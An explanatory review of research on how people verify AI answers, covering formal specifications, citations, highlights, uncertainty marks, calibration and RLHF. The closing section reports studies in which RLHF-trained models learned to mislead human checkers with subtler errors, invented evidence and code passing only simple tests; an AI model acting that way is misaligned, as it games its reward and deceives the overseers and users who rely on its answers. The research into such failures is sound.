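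Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved. Keles also compares proofs with bug reports. A bug report gives one input that makes the program fail, which a person can understand and try. A proof covers all inputs, so a mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can undermine it without causing a visible failure. The proof assistant may also have bugs.

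The human work moves from the proof to the specification, the formal description of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck is choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. The company Succinct had this problem when it used Claude to formalise results from a cryptography paper. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, it reports that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. People had to compare each line of the definitions and statements with the original paper, and the team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until they were readable.

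Models can also help write specifications. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. At that rate, a project with 50 specifications would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one invalid specification, assuming errors were independent. The proof assistant can't detect when a precise, provable specification differs from what the user meant.

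The wording effects in earlier experiments may matter here too, because Fermat's Last Theorem is a negative claim about all whole numbers, and a formal version contains several conditions that the reader has to combine. None of the sources described here timed people checking formal statements or counted the mistakes they missed. Readers can partly guard against such mistakes by checking whether the statement covers a case that it should. For example, the version restricted to odd numbers doesn't cover a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and n = 3, so the reader would know that a condition is wrong without reading the proof.

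## Putting the evidence next to the claim

Few claims come with a proof that a computer can check, so readers usually have to compare them with evidence, which a system can supply in several forms. Suppose the model that told the tenant "The lease does not allow subletting" must also support its answer. The answer is false, because clause 14 allows subletting with the landlord's written consent.

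| Form of support | What the tenant sees | What the tenant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Citation number | A small number that leads to the lease | Open the lease, find the clause and compare |
| Full source | The 30-page lease beside the answer | Find the clause and compare |
| Retrieved passages | Three clauses that share words with the answer | Pick out the relevant clause, if it is there, and compare |
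| Exact link | Clause 14, highlighted | Compare |
| Model's explanation | "Clause 14 stops tenants from subletting freely, so the answer is correct" | Decide whether to believe it |
| Arguments on both sides | One paragraph for the claim and one against | Decide which is stronger |

A full source, a passage and an exact link differ mainly in how much searching the tenant still has to do. An explanation also includes a comparison of the evidence with the claim, and a verdict. This suggests the hypothesis that evidence helps when it shortens the search but leaves the comparison to the reader, and does harm when it supplies the verdict.

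### Passages, full articles and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States check answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the researchers found and what they recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one answer listed drones with thermal cameras when the study had used motion-activated cameras.

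The researchers split the participants into three groups of 54. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| Support | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d' |
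|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 1.8 |

(The times cover correct verdicts only. The last three columns are estimates, which follow from the accuracy, the share of answers accepted and the 30% of answers that were wrong.)

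Passages cut the time by more than a quarter, and overall accuracy did not differ reliably among the three groups. But people with explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers than either other group. Someone who looked only at accuracy and speed might have chosen the explanations.

Sensitivity (d') was nearly the same in all three groups, so the explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, a reader with explanations would miss about 18 errors and reject one correct answer, while a reader with passages would miss about six and reject 11 correct answers. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group, so people had little sense of the difference.

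Irons and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from research on automation. Machines that gather information usually help the people who work with them, but those that also recommend a decision can make people disengage and miss errors. The trust ratings fit this account. People trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the passages or the article, but those who saw explanations put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for passages and 4.1 for the full article.

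However, the explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers had told the AI that wrote them to justify each answer, but participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The AI sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, which probably accounts for many of the errors that this group caught. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people think an AI is checking an answer impartially but it has been told to defend it. An AI that tried to find errors might have helped them more.

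Passages also have limits. When the answer was a list or summary, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were reliably more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may mention only two of the four threats on a list, and readers who can't confirm the rest may reject a correct answer. This would explain why the passage group had the most false alarms.

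### When the explanation is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the same danger in an earlier experiment with harder claims. People had written these claims to fool others, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons" (which was true). Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The passages in this experiment were ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, nearly 1,900 words in total. A 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote the explanations after reading the same paragraphs, and it gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

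| Support | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |

People's overall accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Explanation readers would have scored about 78% overall by accepting ChatGPT's verdict every time, so on average their own judgement made their results slightly worse.

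As models improve, explanations will look better in tests of this kind. People were 8 points more accurate with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, so explanations give higher overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 70% of the time (19 ÷ 27). If people responded the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be about 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with passages, but those reading explanations would still accept nearly two thirds of the model's errors.

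Showing the explanation and the passages together lets readers check one against the other, but there was no sign that this worked better than showing the passages alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, people given both scored 43%, against 54% for people who saw only the passages, though chance could explain that gap. People given both took the time to read them, spending 2.7 minutes per claim, and most said they had relied on the passages. If ChatGPT's verdict does sway readers, putting the evidence beside it may not be enough to prevent that.

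### Arguments on both sides

A system can explain the arguments for and against a claim without giving a verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, and lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. Readers could no longer simply follow the model. They did no better than readers who were given passages.

Arguments on both sides can contain invented facts. In one example, ChatGPT argued for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. It wrote that he ranked third when arguing for the claim and fifth, the correct rank, when arguing against it. It cited Wikipedia both times, so a reader without the article could only guess which argument to believe.

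Readers also got some help because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side. Both arguments then led to the same answer, so readers could infer that it was correct. People mentioned this agreement in about 27% of the reasons they gave for their decisions. Readers would not have this clue with a model that argued equally well for both sides.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested two-sided arguments on people who had almost no way to check the answers. The 125 participants, divided into five groups of 25, had finished high school, and the problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

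| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.4 |
| Explanation in favour, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

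The figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided explanations just made people accept more answers. One-sided explanations did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and people shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong ones. But people who saw the reasoning trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing extra, and they were just as accurate as people shown both sides. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance.

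Arguments for and against an answer may work differently when the reader has no source to consult. In one problem the answer was right, and the argument against it listed mistakes that would have led to a different result, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of an integral. A reader who knows some calculus could use this list to recheck the steps, but someone who can't do the calculation learns only that mistakes are possible, which is true of any answer.

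Participants' ratings were a poor guide here too. The trace was the only one of the three that the model produced while working out its answer, yet participants called it helpful for understanding how the AI reached that answer in only 57% of cases, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides and 83% for the one-sided explanation.

### Linking each number to its cell

When the source is a table, a system can link each number in a sentence to the cell it came from. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, SymGen. SymGen prompts the model to write the name of a data field wherever it would normally write a value. To report that Portland won a basketball game, the model writes "visitor.city" in place of "Portland". A separate program then looks up the field and inserts its value. When the reader hovers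 over the inserted value, a label shows which field it came from.

Because the program copies the value, the model can't mistype it, though it can still choose the wrong field. Two models each wrote 20 summaries of basketball games, and more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. Adding links afterwards, by searching the table for matching values, gave the right field only 35% to 46% of the time. A box score may contain the number 12 many times, and a search for 12 can't distinguish a player's points from his rebounds.

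Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to decide whether such summaries agreed with the statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers had created errors by replacing one field with another whose value differed by at most two. With links, people took 20% less time on average and were just as likely to spot an error. They also felt slightly more confident and found the task easier. One participant wrote that the comparison was possible without links but that "it just took longer to find each piece of data".

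The hypothesis predicts this for a link that shortens the search and leaves the comparison to the reader. But SymGen can't link the words between the numbers. If the summary says Portland "cruised to" a one-point win, both scores can be correct and correctly linked while the description is wrong.

### Highlights that hid errors

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar idea to reasoning. Models repeated the question with its key facts marked, then marked the same facts wherever they appeared in the step-by-step answer, so the reader saw matching colours in both. In a test, 63 students each judged ten answers to maths or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Some students saw answers with the colours, and others saw the same kind of answers without them. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

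| Version | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.4 s | 72% | 21% | 1.4 |
| Highlights | 47.3 s | 55% | 16% | 1.1 |

The highlights saved time, as SymGen's links had, but students missed many more errors with them. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because both versions contained the same answer and the highlights added no verdict. They only showed where the answer's facts came from.

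One possible explanation is that the highlights drew attention to the wrong place. In the bathroom problem, colours could correctly link "10 tiles" and "six inches" to the question, while the mistake was in the step "60 ÷ 12 = 6". A student who finds that all the coloured facts match may stop checking. In the SymGen test, the planted errors were wrong references, so the links led to them. A link may therefore help only when it takes readers to where the error could be.

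Colour alone is probably not the problem, because the interactive text that helped students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues also used matching colours. But that format had other aids, and the students had no time limit.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights improve accuracy when more than about 75% of the answers are right. Accuracy would improve because readers would reject fewer correct answers, though they would also catch fewer wrong ones.

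### Citations that few people check

Students may also have taken the highlights as a sign that the answer was well grounded. Research suggests that people respond to citations this way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random links that had come up for other participants' questions.

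People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see a web address.

Answers with random citations that people had checked got an average trust rating of 7.55, not reliably different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the extra trust the citation had added. But people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check its citations, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also measured only trust, so it can't show whether citations helped anyone recognise a wrong answer.

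A model may cite a source it didn't use. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced the internal components that determine whether one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds a citation. These components depended heavily on whether the same names appeared in the question and the document, and much less on whether the model had drawn on the document's content to build its answer. Larger models may cite differently, but a reader can't tell from the citation number alone whether the model used the source.

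Readers do not necessarily find an answer easier to check when its source is more visible. For *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 104 employees of a technology company about one answer. The answer was about films starring Beyoncé and was shown with a paragraph from Wikipedia. About half of it was wrong. For instance, it called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary. One design numbered the sentences of the source and put those numbers in the answer. The other highlighted the parts of the source the answer was based on.

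| Design | Trust in the system (1 to 7) | Ease of checking the answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer and source | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlighted source | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Both designs raised trust in a system whose answer was still half wrong, and both made people rate the answer as harder to check. Some participants said the markings were distracting. Numbers and highlights did not differ reliably in their effects.

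These ratings are of a single example, and nobody tested whether people found more of the errors. The order of the designs may also have affected the ratings. Everyone saw the plain version first, then six designs that marked how accurate each part of the answer was, and finally the two source designs. After seeing designs that pointed out the errors, people may have been disappointed by ones that left them to compare the answer with the source themselves.

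By contrast, PaperTrail, which showed evidence for each claim and listed omissions, lowered people's trust. The effect may depend on whether the display gives readers something to disagree with or only shows that a source exists.

### What happens when people open the source

In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, six people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot. They could open the cited source, which was either relevant or clearly unrelated. When they opened it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of the answers with an unrelated one.

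This looks like careful use of evidence, but an unrelated source showed only that an answer lacked support, not that it was wrong, because the study split right and wrong answers evenly and balanced them across the kinds of source. Combined with the overall rates, the figures also imply something odd: when people had not opened the source, they adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated one but only about 62% of those with a relevant one. They could not have known the difference without opening the source, so the results need a larger test.

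*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives better evidence that sources can help. In its experiments, sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones, while explanations tended to increase reliance on both. According to the paper, broken or worthless links would presumably not help in the same way.

Even relevant passages can mislead readers if the decisive one is missing. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people shown these paragraphs were much less accurate on the other claims. In the tenant's case, a search for words from the claim could miss clause 14, because the clause says "underlet", and return three clauses that don't contradict the claim.

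If the model chooses the passage, it could quote a clause that forbids the tenant to transfer the whole lease and leave out clause 14. The tenant could then compare the quotation carefully with the claim and still reach the wrong verdict. A system could reduce this risk by running a separate search for evidence against the claim, including synonyms such as "underlet", and by keeping the full lease one click away.

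## Marking which parts of an answer are uncertain

Readers rarely have time to check a whole answer, so it would help them to know which parts are most likely to be wrong. A system can try to mark these parts with a doubt score, shown as a colour, a percentage or a word such as "probably". The score often comes from the same model that wrote the answer, and it adds no evidence.

### One answer marked three ways

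Suppose the tenant asks about subletting again, and the model answers, "You may sublet a room. Clause 14 allows it with the landlord's written consent, although the landlord has 28 days to refuse." The lease sets no deadline, so the model has invented the 28 days. The table shows how the answer might look with doubt scores at three levels. The percentages are made up, and a higher percentage means more doubt.

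| Level | What the tenant sees | What the tenant would check first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | "Uncertainty: 25%" next to the answer | No particular part |
| Relations between statements | "You may sublet a room" (20%), supported by "Clause 14 allows it with written consent" (10%) and opposed by "The landlord has 28 days to refuse" (45%) | The statement about refusal |
| Words | "28" in dark red (60%), "refuse" in pale red (30%), the rest unmarked | The number, then a harmless verb |

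A program can get a score for the whole answer by asking the model for a percentage. For relations, the model divides its answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, then gives each a percentage. Word scores can come from the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes. Models write in tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. If a word consists of k tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, its score is:

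doubt = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a score of 1 − 0.36^(1/3), or about 29%.

This score shows how easily the model could have written something else at that point. The model may be uncertain about the fact, or several words may fit equally well. In the example, "refuse" is marked because "object" would have worked just as well. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to wording as a weakness of scores based on word probabilities.

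### Medical answers with and without marks

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested all three levels on the same answers. They recruited 275 people in the United States and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, leaving 192, with 48 in each of four groups. The participants had used language models before and did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes/no medical questions with help from answers by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could click links in the answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

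The first group saw no marks. The second saw words shaded in red, with a slider that hid the less doubtful ones. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth saw a single bar for the whole answer.

| Marks | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
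| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0%* | No reliable change | No reliable change | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Relations | 66.9% | 31.8%* | 24.7%* | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change | 4.09* | 61.7% |

(An asterisk marks a reliable difference from the group without marks.)

Marking words raised the odds of agreeing with the AI by 62%. Marking relations lowered the odds of clicking a link by 58% and the odds of searching by 19%. Marking relations also lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for the whole-answer bar. The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, time taken or confidence in the AI's answers.

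With word marks, people agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, as the hit and false alarm rates show. The last column is calculated from the group averages.

| Marks | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Words | 43% | 11% | 1.0 |
| Relations | 48% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |

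Word marks therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept answers without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The lower sensitivity (d') with the whole-answer bar could easily be due to chance, because each rate is based on only about 190 judgements.

The agreement result is also fairly weak, because the difference of 5.6 percentage points only just reached significance and was one of about 30 comparisons with the unmarked group. The results for relation marks are more convincing because several measures point the same way. People who saw these marks clicked and searched less, and they more often reported basing their answer on the AI (74.3%, compared with 67.5% without marks). But the size of the effect is uncertain because some of the published figures don't match. The fall in searches from 34.2% to 24.7% works out to an odds ratio of about 0.63,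 not the published 0.81. For link clicks in the relation group, the paper gives rates of 12% after right answers and 20% after wrong ones in one place, and 20% and 37% in another.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because each level had its own scoring method and its own display. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that these differences reflect how such systems work in practice, and that using one method for all three levels would have put some at a disadvantage. But people who were shown relation marks also saw the answer as a diagram of arguments, which might have discouraged searching even without scores. A group that saw only the diagram would have settled this.

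### When a mark replaces a check

Doubt scores sometimes prompted people to check answers, as they should. One participant who saw whole-answer scores wrote of having to "really dig" to check an answer with a score of about 50%. But 12 people in the relation group explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. Some trusted the AI, and others felt it had already summarised everything they needed.

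Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the relation diagram as a kind of internal verification. Reading arguments for and against a claim, with a number on each, feels like checking it. But the model produced both the arguments and the numbers, so even a careful reader got no independent evidence from them. This group's lower confidence fits that explanation, since people who had looked at fewer outside sources had less reason to be sure.

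Marking uncertain words may also lead readers to check less, because they may assume the unmarked words are safe. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, four of them wrong, and the system marks six claims, three of them wrong. A reader with time for only six checks would find three errors by following the marks, and an average of 1.2 by choosing at random. But a reader who would have checked all 20 claims without the marks, and now checks only the marked ones, misses one error, which is in a claim the model was confident about.

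Less checking did no measurable harm in this experiment. People without marks clicked links on more than half of the questions and were no more accurate than people who saw relation marks. The questions may have been too hard for the sources to help much. Skipping a check could do more harm in a task like the tenant's, where one clause determines the answer.

The quality of the scores matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to show what current systems produce, so they did not pick answers with good scores. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers. Better scores might have had different effects.

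### Colouring phrases by accuracy

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, studied scores that were nearly perfect. The scores showed how well each part of an answer agreed with a source, rather than the model's own doubt, and were coloured from red for poor agreement to green for good. The study compared three designs: colouring everything, colouring only the parts that scored below a cut-off, and adding the scores as numbers. Each design had one version for phrases and another for single words or terms.

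The study had two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. The first used the half-wrong answer about Beyoncé's films. Its participants were almost certainly the same people as in the 2024 survey of source highlighting by Do and colleagues, because the sample descriptions and all the average ratings for the colour designs match. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence. The second experiment used new participants and two new questions, one medical and one about human resources.

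| Design | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 4.29 | 4.81 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| All phrases coloured | 4.74* | 5.03 | 3.31* | 3.67* |
| All words coloured | 4.72* | 4.23* | 3.62* | 3.34* |
| Words with numbers | 4.32 | 3.57* | 3.54* | 2.94 |

(All ratings are from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a reliable difference from no marks, in either direction.)

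People liked coloured phrases best in both experiments, but rated them reliably easier to check than plain text only in the first. They rated coloured words easier to check than plain text in the first experiment, but harder in the second. Do and colleagues suggest that the ratings changed because the answer in the first experiment had only ten marked terms, while those in the second had 17 and 39.

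The study measured only opinions. Participants didn't have to find errors and weren't timed, so it can't show whether colours help people check faster or more accurately. The ease ratings are also ambiguous, partly because everyone saw the plain version first. People may have found it easier to compare the answer with the source, or they may have simply relied on the colours to judge it. With these scores, relying on the colours would have worked well, because the researchers knew where the errors were. They set the scores by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they calculated them by comparing the altered answer with a correct version, which a real system doesn't have.

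Colours seemed to bring trust closer to what the answer deserved. People who had first thought the answer accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours, and people who had noticed the errors trusted it more. But the first group had only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other. People selected for an unusually high rating also tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever they see in between, so the colours may not have caused the drop.

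### How likely is "likely"?

Models also express doubt in words, which readers interpret differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. In the survey on the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* page, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 65% to 75%, so many readers roughly agree, but the other half of the answers were at or outside those limits.

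Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60 to 90% at NATO. An event with a 95% chance is therefore "likely" on the climate panel's scale but not on the other two.

Printing the numerical range beside a probability word helps readers interpret the word as intended. In an experiment reported in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read statements from US intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. The researchers compared each range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the overlap is 10 points and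 the span is 19, which gives 53%.

The average was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". It improved much less when people had a link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when they pointed at the word. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened such a table only about one time in eight.

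"Unlikely" was the word people interpreted least consistently, and replacing it with its opposite can change the message. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses averages pooled from 20 older studies of human readers, in which the values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. "The repair is unlikely to fail" would therefore suggest a chance of success about 15 percentage points higher than "the repair is likely to succeed", though this is an extrapolation because the averages describe the words, not these sentences.

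Petridis and colleagues also asked 19 language models what the words meant. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Many people interpret "possible" as either close to zero or close to 50%, so the human average describes few of them. If models use the words the same way in their answers, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the model meant. But the researchers only asked models to convert between words and numbers, so the study doesn't show how models choose words when they answer questions.

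### What readers infer from an explanation

Most answers contain no doubt words, so readers have to guess how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities of its possible answers.

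The researchers measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78%, and people's estimates scored 59 to 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that people did not get from the models' explanations.

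People also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Even someone with good judgement would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers if they expected a chatbot's usual accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

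In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers whose explanations opened with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident. Typical long explanations had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. However, people told right answers from wrong ones no better with the long explanations (54%) than with the nine-word versions (57%). Adding a paragraph of explanation may therefore raise readers' confidence without helping them judge the answer.

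Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence seems to help people judge whether an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect by keeping only the trials in which the wording happened to match the confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But people did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could tell an answer was doubtful but didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one. No group used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, and the models, including GPT-3.5, are now old.

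### Checking a claim of "70% likely"

Suppose a model writes that the landlord is 70% likely to agree to a sublet, and the landlord refuses. The refusal doesn't show that the model was wrong, because even if 70% is correct, landlords will refuse in about three such cases in ten. A single outcome can refute only a claim of 0% or 100%.

A "70% likely" label can be tested by checking many claims that carry it. If a model gives that label to 100 independent claims, about 70 should turn out true, and anything from about 61 to 79 would be unsurprising. A count of 50 would be strong evidence that the model is overconfident. Ten claims provide little evidence, because anything from four to nine true claims would be unsurprising.

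A common way to summarise such a record is the expected calibration error. It sorts claims into groups by their stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented record of 200 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
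| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |

The error is (100 × 10 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 15) ÷ 200 = 8 points. Labels can have a low error and still not help the reader decide which claims to check. For example, a model that is right 74% of the time would have an error of zero if it labeled every claim "74% likely".

A model's track record can also be used to assign probabilities to words such as "likely". Duan and colleagues collected answers in which models had used such words and noted which answers were right. For each model, they then gave each word the value that best predicted the model's results. If every answer contained one such word, and "likely" answers were right 62% of the time, "likely" would mean about 62% for that model. For rare words, the method also draws on words with similar meanings. These values generally predicted errors better than a table of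 what the words mean to people.

Individual readers rarely see enough answers to build such a record, so the developer or the organisation using the model would have to keep and publish it. The record would also need to cover questions similar to the reader's own, since good results on school maths are little evidence of good results on leases.

For many claims about documents, the reader doesn't need a record. If a model says "The lease probably allows subletting," the word "probably" expresses the model's uncertainty. Clause 14 settles the question, so the tenant can ignore the word and read the clause. The tenant can't use the lease to check a claim that the landlord will probably agree.

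## Training models to write answers people can check

A designer can add links or colours after a model has written its answer, but training has already influenced the wording, the length and the order of the argument. Developers often reward a model for answers that people approve of or that are correct. Either reward can produce text that is hard to check.

### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the language model to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

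A model can raise its ratings by being right more often or, because people miss errors, by making its errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happened with two small models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

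The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

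Thirty-five people then checked answers against the passage, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python checked programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
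| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the second row, people's verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model was right about half the time, so someone who accepted every answer would have been wrong only about half the time. Greater leniency therefore can't explain the result, and people must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

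The people checking the answers tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their mistakes about cause and effect were subtler, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One wrong answer quoted made-up economic figures, and the person checking it cited them as a reason to agree.

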